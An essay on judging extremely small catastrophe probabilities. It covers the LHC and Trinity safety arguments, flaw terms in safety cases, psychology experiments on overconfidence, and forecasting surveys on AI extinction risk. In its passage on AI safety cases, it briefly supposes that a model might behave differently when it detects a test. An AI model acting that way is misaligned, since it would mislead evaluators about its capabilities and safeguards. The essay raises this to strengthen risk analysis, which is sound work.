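The main fear about the LHC was that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) describes how the case for the LHC's safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. A year later a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned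 it, and CERN stopped relying on it. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano published a new analysis that relied partly on observations of dense stars called white dwarfs.

Ord and colleagues calculate that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, that analysis would have to show that the flaw term is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, because the destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people. If only one argument of this quality in 10,000 has a serious error, the chance of disaster if this argument failed would have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming so low a figure without a further argument is too bold. They conclude that the safety report should not be the last word, which is a weaker claim than that the LHC was dangerous.

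The 1999 assurance failed within two years, so P(not A) was not tiny. But each time an argument failed, physicists found another reason to expect safety, which suggests that P(X|not A) was low. That inference would be stronger if the reviewers had been willing to reach a different answer, but Johnson reports that John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion".

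### "Three in a million" at the Trinity test

The best-known estimate of this kind concerns the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen in the air fuse and set off a chain reaction around the world. Popular accounts often claim, on poor evidence, that the physicists calculated the chance as three in a million and went ahead.

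Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that physicists had studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere since 1942 and had ruled it out before the Trinity test. The best-known written analysis, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Where they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei caused fusion. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay on the report, explains that losses were still always at least 1.6 times the gains, and that no bomb could heat enough air to get near that point. The 1.6 is a ratio of energies. The report gives no probability of catastrophe, and according to Kent, no one could derive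 one from its contents.

"Three in a million" comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chances were "more than approximately three in one million", and the calculated chances were slightly lower. The number was originally a limit on acceptable risk, and the article does not give the calculated result.

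In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure.

The number has changed in later accounts. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives "one in three million", about nine times lower, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives 3 in 10 million. Jason Matheny, as director of the Georgetown research center CSET, wrote that by one account the physicist Enrico Fermi put the probability as high as 10%. Matheny also wrote that the calculations ruling out the catastrophe came only after the test, which contradicts Bethe.

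People who write about AI still cite the story as a precedent. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent system, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. But if Bethe was right, Compton's own number was an unsupported judgment.

When the story resurfaced in 1975, Bethe replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." This is right if probability means a long-run frequency, but it doesn't settle what degree of belief was reasonable in 1945, when the calculations could still have contained a mistake. Emilio Segrè, a physicist on the project, recalled that colleagues assured him the atmosphere would not catch fire, but he still thought that "they can always make a slip", which is the possibility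 the flaw term represents. In 1954, at Castle Bravo, designers from the same laboratory were wrong about which nuclei would take part in a fusion reaction.

### How dangerous a flawed argument is

The most serious objection to Ord and colleagues is that a bad argument for safety doesn't make something dangerous. If astronomers make a mistake in calculating that an asteroid will miss the Earth, it will probably still miss, because the Earth is a small target. In the earlier example, the expert's figure was 10⁻⁶ and the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, so the flaw term exceeds the expert's figure only if P(X|not A) is above about one in a thousand. If P(X|not A) is one in a million, the flaw term is 10⁻⁹, and the decision-maker can ignore it.

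This objection limits the conclusion but leaves the formula intact. P(X|not A) is roughly what a sensible person would believe without the argument, so it depends on how much reason there already was to worry. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. The situation is different when a developer argues that an AI model can't help someone build a biological weapon. If that argument is wrong, the model has the capability, and safety depends on its other safeguards and on whether anyone tries to misuse it. An estimate of one in a thousand would then need its own justification.

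Cautious assumptions can also lower P(X|not A). At Los Alamos, a mistake would have mattered only if it was in the dangerous direction and large enough to cancel the deliberate exaggeration. But Ord and colleagues warn that cautious inputs don't protect against a wrong theory or a missing mechanism. Konopinski and colleagues acknowledged this when they mentioned the "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way.

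Another objection is that someone has to estimate P(not A) too, so the formula replaces one elicited judgment with two. But P(not A) is usually between one in ten and one in a thousand, a range in which people's judgments can be checked. If reviewers re-examined 300 old safety arguments and found no serious flaws, the rule of three would support an upper bound of 1%. They could also test how often assessors are right when they say they are 99% sure, although experiments have found that people are often overconfident at that level. P(X|not A) is much harder to check, because that requires a collection of flawed arguments about similar dangers and a record of what happened next. Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult part of the formula to estimate.

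Critics also worry that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost any action, as long as someone claimed it could cause a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. In their main example, they raise a report's estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's number should stand. The weighted average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

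### Adding a second argument

A flaw in one argument matters less if another argument supports the same conclusion. Safety engineers call such a combination a multi-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, show why a single argument may not be enough. If a protection system responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. If they are only 99% sure that the tests do, and cautiously treat the claim as false if they don't, their doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce that doubt below 1%.

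Two independent legs that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%, because the claim loses its support only if both fail. But Bloomfield and Littlewood think real arguments are unlikely to be independent. They also note that engineers who know the weaknesses of the first leg can design the second to avoid them, which could in theory give even more confidence than independent legs would.

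If several safety arguments rely on the same assumption, the chance that they are all flawed is at least the chance that the assumption is wrong. Suppose two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If a tenth of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, the chance that both are flawed is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. With a third argument that uses the same assumption, the chance that all three are flawed would be hardly any lower.

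Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a case like this for software. One leg of the argument is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The other is a set of failure-free tests, in which an "oracle" decides whether each output is correct. If the specification is wrong, the proof shows only that the program meets a wrong specification, and the oracle is also more likely to accept wrong outputs. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof to the tests reduced doubt about the program to a third of its previous level, which is much less than a thousandfold reduction.

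Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a completely successful second leg reduced confidence. This could happen if wrong specifications are easier to satisfy than right ones. A successful proof would then be evidence that the specification is wrong, which would cast doubt on the oracle and therefore on the tests. They leave open whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

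In the 2008 LHC analysis, Giddings and Mangano combined three arguments. The first was that black holes should decay quickly. The second was that if they didn't, those made in a collider could be dangerous while those made in nature were harmless only if they shed their electric charge, which is unlikely for black holes that don't decay. The third was that if they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider this combination much stronger than any one of the arguments. But the arguments may share errors. Kent had already pointed out, about RHIC, that limits based on astronomical observations also rely on physical theory, so a mistake in the theory could affect both the theoretical arguments and the observational limits. The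 reviewers also had a lot in common, since all five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety were from CERN's theory division, and one of them was Mangano.

Ord and colleagues recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations, that analysts try other theories and models, and that a "red team" argue for the danger. They expect such methods to reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases. That depends on the checkers not making the same mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a "very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of the laboratory that built it. Four engineering reviews had also missed the error. If each review had an independent 90% chance of catching it, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. The Castle Romeo nuclear test, held after Castle Bravo,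 had three times its predicted yield because the prediction contained the same mistake about lithium as the one for Castle Bravo.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might raise confidence that an AI system is safe. For example, a developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability and that its safeguards would block any misuse. But if both claims rely on tests, and the model behaves differently when it detects a test, both could be wrong for the same reason.

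## Laboratory experiments on extreme confidence and small probabilities

The error rate of careful safety arguments depends partly on how often people are wrong when they feel certain. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s by asking people questions with known answers. They have also studied whether people can tell small probabilities apart, and whether the size of a small probability affects their choices.

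An expert has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, the official who reads the estimate has to understand how one in a million differs from one in 100,000, and whoever decides what to do has to give that difference the right weight. A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, so an experiment on how much people would pay to avoid a risk is weak evidence of how well experts estimate risks.

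### A million to one

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiments on extreme confidence in 1977. Plous describes them in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In the first, people answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that each answer was right. When they said they were absolutely sure, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

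People might have misunderstood probabilities, so the second experiment used odds, which also left room for much more extreme answers. Each question named two causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning. People picked the one that kills more Americans and gave the odds that they had picked correctly. Their odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3:1. But when they gave odds of 100:1, they were right only 73% of the time, which is odds of a little under 3:1. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9:1.

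In a third experiment, the psychologists first gave a 20-minute lecture on odds and handed out a chart that converted them into probabilities. People still gave odds of 1,000:1 when 5:1 would have been accurate. In the fourth, the psychologists asked 42 people whether they would bet money on the answers they had rated at 50:1 or better. Thirty-nine said yes, and their overconfidence would have cost them more than $140 in total. Finally, the psychologists offered to play the bets with a new group of 19 people, and 13 agreed. They were wrong on 12% of the answers, though odds of 50:1 or better imply an error rate of at most about 2%. All of them would have lost money if the psychologists had not waived the losses.

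| Experiment | Answers given odds of 1,000,000:1 or more | Share right | Wrong answers (approximate) | Wrong answers expected if the odds were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 157 | 90% | 16 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 47 | 96% | 2 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 360 | 94% | 22 | 0.0004 |

Altogether, people were wrong in about 40 of 564 answers, roughly 70,000 times as often as their odds implied. The percentages are not precise, because each person gave several of these answers and many people probably made the same mistakes. But this imprecision is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly five orders of magnitude, especially one that appeared in all three experiments.

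The bets also show that a betting price is limited evidence of accuracy. People who are willing to bet at the odds they state probably believe those odds, but these participants believed theirs and were still wrong.

Even so, the extreme odds helped to show which answers were more likely to be wrong. In the second experiment, people were wrong on 27% of the answers they rated at 100:1 and 10% of those they rated at a million to one. The stated odds rose by a factor of 10,000 between these two levels, but the true odds of being right rose by a factor of only about three. Accuracy hardly rose between 3:1 and 100:1. Someone who knew these results could treat "a million to one" as "nine to one", but only for similar questions answered by similar people.

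Experts often give a range instead of a single figure, and people are overconfident about ranges too. Plous cites a 1982 review of studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. Over nearly 15,000 judgments, the right answer was outside the range 32% of the time. An expert who is "98% sure" that a failure rate is below some upper bound is making a similar judgment.

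### Causes that nobody listed

An expert who doesn't trust a direct guess can break the problem into parts. Engineers often do this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete.

Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a tree diagram of reasons a car won't start. One group saw a full tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 such cases belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that was missing three of the branches. If the first group assigned 40 cases to those three branches, the second group should have added about 40 to "all other problems". They added far too few, and Fischhoff and colleagues describe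 people as "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out. Some of the people tested were experienced mechanics. People also judged a branch to be more important when the researchers split it into two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, examined why people underestimate the probability of causes omitted from a fault tree. People might have trusted the tree to include everything important, or been unsure which causes belonged in which branch. The main reason was that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and the omitted causes didn't come to mind. Uncertainty about the branches made the underestimation worse.

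These experiments didn't involve extreme probabilities, because the car had already failed to start and participants only divided the probability among possible causes. But the same oversight causes a much larger relative error when the total is small. If an analyst lists ten ways that a system could cause a catastrophe and their probabilities add up to 10⁻⁶, leaving out one branch with a probability of 10⁻⁴ makes the total about a hundred times too low. The designers of Castle Bravo made a similar mistake when they left out lithium-7.

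### Were the questions unfair?

Critics of this research have argued that people looked overconfident because psychologists asked tricky questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) gives the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong, because the rule that a colder city is farther north usually works but fails here. Quiz writers like such questions. Somebody whose rule works 90% of the time is right to feel 90% confident, but will look overconfident on a quiz that contains mostly exceptions.

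To test this, the experimenters drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. Their average confidence was 13.8 percentage points higher than their accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, but 0.9 points lower on the randomly chosen cities. When the experimenters picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the students were overconfident on those too.

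This is good evidence that earlier studies exaggerated how overconfident people are on average, but people were still overconfident when they said they were certain. On the general-knowledge questions, students who said they were 100% sure were right 72.4% of the time. On the random sample of cities they were right 90.8% of the time, so using a random sample cut the error rate by about two-thirds, to 9%. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors occur because people treat an answer they can recall directly as certain and make no allowance for the chance that they have misremembered it.

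A fair sample of questions is also a doubtful standard for people who assess risks. Experts are asked how likely a system is to kill a million people when it already worries somebody, not when it is a randomly chosen piece of software. The systems that cause worry may well be the ones where the usual rules fail. If so, the questions put to experts on AI are more like those in the quiz than those about random cities.

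Gigerenzer and colleagues also got more realistic estimates by asking the students, at the end, what percentage of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were right. The students estimated 93%, even though they had been "absolutely certain" of each one. The true figure across both sets of questions was 88.8%. An interviewer could similarly ask an expert how many of the things they have been this sure about turned out to be false. Telling students about overconfidence beforehand made no difference, and offering a prize for the best performance made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

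### Random error that looks like bias

People's probability estimates are sometimes not extreme enough. *Affective and Cognitive Factors Influencing Sensitivity to Probabilistic Information* (Tyszka and Sawicki, 2011) describes a study in which people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimated that of common ones. If experts made the same error with AI, their estimates of remote catastrophes would be too high.

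Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show that random error alone could produce this pattern. They suppose that a person estimates the probability of an event by searching memory and counting how many past episodes include it. Each time the person checks an episode, there is a chance *d* of misreading it, so that a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. If the true proportion is *P*, the average estimate is

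*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*d* = *P* + *d* − 2*dP*

Episodes without a rare event far outnumber episodes with it, so more are misread as containing the event than as lacking it, which pushes the estimate up. For a common event, mistakes push the estimate down, and at *P* = 0.5 they cancel out.

They tested the model by asking people about Irish weather. Many answers broke the rules of probability. In the first experiment, 49% of the estimates for combinations such as "cloudy and cold" were higher than the same person's estimate for one of the two parts, although a combination can't be more likely than either part. But the model predicts that the errors will cancel if one adds the estimates for two events and subtracts the estimates for "both" and "either". By the rules of probability the result should be 0, and on average it was 0.66 on a 100-point scale. In other sums, the model predicts that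 exactly one *d* will be left over. For example, the rules of probability require people's estimates for "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" to add up to their estimate for "cold". In sums of this type, the total for the parts was about 26 points higher than the estimate for the whole. Across four such tests, the estimate of *d* was about 0.25.

The model does not work for probabilities as small as one in a million. With *d* at 0.25, people would on average estimate a one-in-a-million event at 25.00005% and a one-in-a-thousand event at 25.05%, but people do not think they have a 25% chance of winning the lottery. The participants also answered in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the smallest nonzero probability they could give was 1%, which is 10,000 times larger than one in a million. Experts have no memories of AI catastrophes to count, so one who gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ must have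 reached it in some other way.

Random error makes extreme probability judgments less reliable, even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 hazards with a true probability of 10⁻⁴ and ten with a true probability of 10⁻⁶. The judge's estimates are correct 80% of the time, 100 times too high 10% of the time, and 100 times too low 10% of the time. The judge will then assign a probability of 10⁻⁶ to about 108 hazards, of which about eight have that true probability and 100 have a true probability of 10⁻⁴. The average true probability of the 108 is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 90 times the judge's estimate.

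The result depends on hazards of 10⁻⁴ being much more common than hazards of 10⁻⁶. If they are, a decision-maker who hears "one in a million" from an unbiased judge should still expect the true probability to be higher. Random error can also explain how people overestimate rare causes of death and yet were overconfident in the 1977 experiments, because the first result comes from grouping judgments by the true frequency and the second from grouping them by the stated one. Averaging several independent judgments reduces random error, but it does not correct a false belief that all the judges share.

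### Where people are well calibrated

Some professionals give accurate probabilities. Plous compares weather forecasters' predictions of rain, which were almost perfectly calibrated, with doctors' diagnoses of pneumonia, which were badly overconfident. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. All of these groups except the doctors get regular feedback. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year.

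People can't get this kind of feedback on one-in-a-million judgments, because the events almost never happen. Rain is common enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, so their record is evidence about probabilities like 10% or 70%. It isn't known whether people who learn to judge those well also judge extreme ones well. Formal protocols for expert judgment, which engineers have used in the nuclear industry, are meant to make up for missing feedback by training experts and giving more weight to those who do well on test questions. But this scoring also depends on experts getting the questions wrong reasonably often.

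Feedback can improve an expert's judgment of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, if those steps happen often enough to observe. A security specialist who predicts every week whether testers will get past a safeguard could become well calibrated on that question. The extreme probability would then come from combining such judgments, which raises doubts about whether the steps are independent and whether the analysis leaves out other paths to the catastrophe.

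### Do trivia questions resemble risk assessment?

Experiments on less trivial subjects have also found overconfidence, including among professionals. In a 1965 study that Plous describes, Stuart Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 students a case history of a troubled young man in four parts. After each part they answered the same multiple-choice questions. After the first part they were right 26% of the time, barely better than chance, and their average confidence was 33%. As they read more, they became more confident but not significantly more accurate, and by the end over 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists did no better than the students. Other researchers collected more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and other people's behavior, and found overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

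These results suggest that overconfidence isn't confined to trivia, but none of them concern extreme probabilities. The 1977 experiments are still the main evidence on those, and there are two reasons to be careful in applying them to risk.

The first is speed. Gigerenzer and colleagues limit their theory to spontaneous confidence, which people feel without long reflection. An analyst who works on a problem for months and has colleagues check the result should make fewer mistakes than a student answering a hundred questions. But an expert who types a number into a survey form is in much the same position as the student. The answer format can also affect the number, since people surveyed about human extinction have given far lower probabilities when answering in odds than in percentages.

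The second is what happens when the reasoning fails. Someone who confuses absinthe with amethyst will get the answer wrong, but an AI model may still be safe even if the argument for its safety contains a mistake. So the 1977 results do not imply that a tenth of the catastrophes that experts judge to be one in a million will happen. In the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, the experiments are evidence about P(not A), the chance that confident reasoning is flawed, but not about P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if it is. Suppose a quick judgment of 10⁻⁶ has a 10% chance of resting on a mistake, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the stated figure but only a thousandth of 10%.

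### Telling small probabilities apart

Even if an expert produces an accurate figure, the people who receive it still have to understand it. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told members of the public the probability of a serious accident at different chemical plants, to see whether they could judge the plants' relative safety. They tried several kinds of comparison with other risks, such as death in a car accident.

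Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need a lot of context before they can judge differences between low probabilities. Describing other situations and showing where each one lies on the probability scale seemed to work, since people could draw on their own sense of how risky those situations are. They explain this by "evaluability", the idea that a number is hard to evaluate if the reader doesn't know what would count as high or low. Most people know whether $40 is a lot for a sandwich, but not whether a one-in-a-million risk is high for a chemical plant.

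Tyszka and Sawicki report a similar result from medicine. Researchers presented the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome in four ways, and people could tell two levels of risk apart only when shown a scale that included other risks. Ritchie's examples of a royal flush and a lightning strike could serve the same purpose for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Tyszka and Sawicki conveyed probabilities to women without numbers by showing them a quick series of 100 photographs, of which between one and 20 showed a child with Down's syndrome and the rest a healthy child. The photographs worried the women less than the same information in numbers or charts did. In a second study of emotional subjects, the method also made people more sensitive to differences in probability. But it can't show very small risks. Each photograph took 0.9 seconds including the gap, so a series long enough to show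 a one-in-a-million risk would last more than ten days.

### Weighting small probabilities in a choice

People can understand that one risk is ten times another and still treat the two alike. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) asked law students how much they would pay to remove arsenic from their drinking water. Some read that this would eliminate a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, and others a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Half of each group read a plain description of the cancer, and the other half read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The students chose from seven amounts, ranging from $0 to "$800 or more". The table shows the results at Harvard.

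| Risk eliminated | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

Students would pay about four times as much to eliminate a risk ten times larger when the cancer was described plainly, but only 1.2 times as much on average when it was described vividly. With the vivid description, the median payment was higher for the smaller risk. Dividing the average payment by the risk gives the price of preventing one case of cancer. For the vividly described cancer, that price was $25 million at the larger risk and $211 million at the smaller one.

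The two Harvard groups asked about the one-in-a-million risk had only 19 and 15 students. An earlier run at the University of Chicago produced the same medians, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser consider it too small for firm conclusions. Each student also saw only one of the two risks, so difficulty understanding the number without a comparison may partly explain the results. But the students who read the plain description also saw only one risk, and the number did affect their answers. This suggests that emotion reduced the weight students gave to the probability.

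Sunstein and Zeckhauser also discuss an earlier experiment in which the probabilities were easy to understand. People would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20, they would pay 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance. An AI catastrophe is more like the shock than the loss of $20, so a board or a minister who hears a vivid account of one may respond in much the same way to a probability of 10⁻⁴ as to one of 10⁻⁶.

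Strong emotion tends to make people spend too much on remote risks, but others ignore such risks. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory experiments in which many people offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, apparently because they treated its probability as zero. A group average can hide this, since some members may pay far too much and others nothing.

Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested how people choose between small risks. They gave 519 people between 3,000 and 7,000 points and offered them two gambles. In one version, only one of the gambles carried a tiny chance of losing every point, and people slightly preferred the other. In the second version, both gambles carried this risk, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for one and 15 in 10,000 for the other. Most people chose the riskier gamble, which paid more when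 it went well. They seemed to notice whether there was a risk but not how large it was.

Many participants had fewer than 5,000 points to lose, and for them the dangerous gamble was a reasonable choice because its higher winnings made up for the extra risk. But people with 7,000 points chose it about as often as people with 3,000. Perfors and Van Dam then asked for a strategy for 2,000 rounds. Over that many rounds, the chance of losing everything at least once is about 18% with the safer gamble and 95% with the dangerous one. Even then, among people whose strategy used only one gamble, slightly more picked the dangerous one.

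"Everything" in this experiment was worth between 30 and 70 cents, and people might take more care with something that mattered to them. The smallest probabilities Perfors and Van Dam could find in earlier laboratory tasks were around 1 in 200. Experimenters can offer real gambles at 1 in 10,000, but almost no participants will experience the loss. At one in a million, experimenters depend on hypothetical questions like the one about arsenic.

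## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on AI and extinction risk

Forecasting tournaments give people months to think, colleagues to argue with and prizes for doing well, whereas volunteers in laboratory experiments usually answer quickly and lose little by being wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the largest tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022.

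### Four months of argument

The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments about world events, and experts on particular threats. Over four stages they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

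FRI defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
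| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 was exactly one in a million. The experts' median was 1 in 5,000, or 200 times higher. For 2100 the medians differed by a factor of eight, so the relative disagreement was larger for the earlier date, for which both groups gave lower probabilities.

A median also hides disagreement within a group. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million, a figure many of them would have rejected. Their initial answers ranged from zero to 21.9%. With about 88 people answering, the highest answer alone is enough to raise the group's average to 0.25%, or 2,500 times the median.

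The small estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. When FRI asked separately about extinction from any cause by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 1%, about twice the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes. For 2030 it was 0.01%, nearly seven times the sum, so an analyst's total for that year depends heavily on whether they use the direct estimate or add up the separate ones. Engineered pathogens and unlisted causes could explain part of the gap, and medians don't have to add up even when each person's estimates are consistent.

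Months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as embarrassing feedback became less likely. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

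### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, FRI first showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

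The answer format and the examples changed together, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Percentages may have kept people's answers between 1 and 99. The examples may have suggested that an answer in the millions was normal, and both medians were close to the rarest example quoted here. To separate these explanations, FRI could show the same examples as percentages, or ask for odds after showing only common events such as die rolls.

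Nobody appears to have tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected a weaker effect on both groups because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, and the superforecasters' 0.0001% shows that they could give tiny answers as percentages. But even a much weaker effect could matter. If experts' answers fell by two orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, their 3% for AI extinction by 2100 would become 3 in 10,000.

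Switching between percentages and odds changed the size of the public's answers far more than the ratio between them. People put the risk of extinction from AI at two-fifths of the total extinction risk when answering in percentages, and at half when answering in odds. The survey is therefore almost no evidence of the order of magnitude of the risk, but it may be weak evidence of how people rank AI among the possible causes. It is weak because a consistent person can't put the risk from AI above the total in either format.

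Rankings of the threats agree only in part. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which he defines more broadly than extinction, over a century at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural causes. The superforecasters also ranked AI first, but they considered extinction through nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction through engineered pathogens, whereas Ord considered a catastrophe from engineered pathogens 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war.

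### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Prizes for accuracy have the same flaw as bets on extinction. Forecasters can collect them only if humanity survives, in which case a forecast of zero would have scored best. Most participants also won't live to see the outcome of forecasts for 2100.

For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. The organizer splits accurate forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person more the closer they come to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to match its median is to work out the true answer.

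Suppose three people must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or make no effort and say zero. Each of these outcomes is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the research, and if they all expect research to lead everyone to the same answer.

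That last condition is doubtful for AI risk, where four months of shared research left the two groups far apart.

In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different incentives on questions whose answers could be checked. People under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and the researchers think the ranking has held up well. Neither study tested forecasts of one-in-a-million probabilities.

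The method can also discourage people from using what they alone know. A forecaster who has read an obscure article should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss the article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't help when the whole group shares a false belief, because the scoring then rewards people for predicting that belief.

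A prize based on squared distance, as the 2021 paper proposes, also has the Brier score's weakness. When the other team's median is one in a million, someone whose answer is 100 times too high loses almost nothing.

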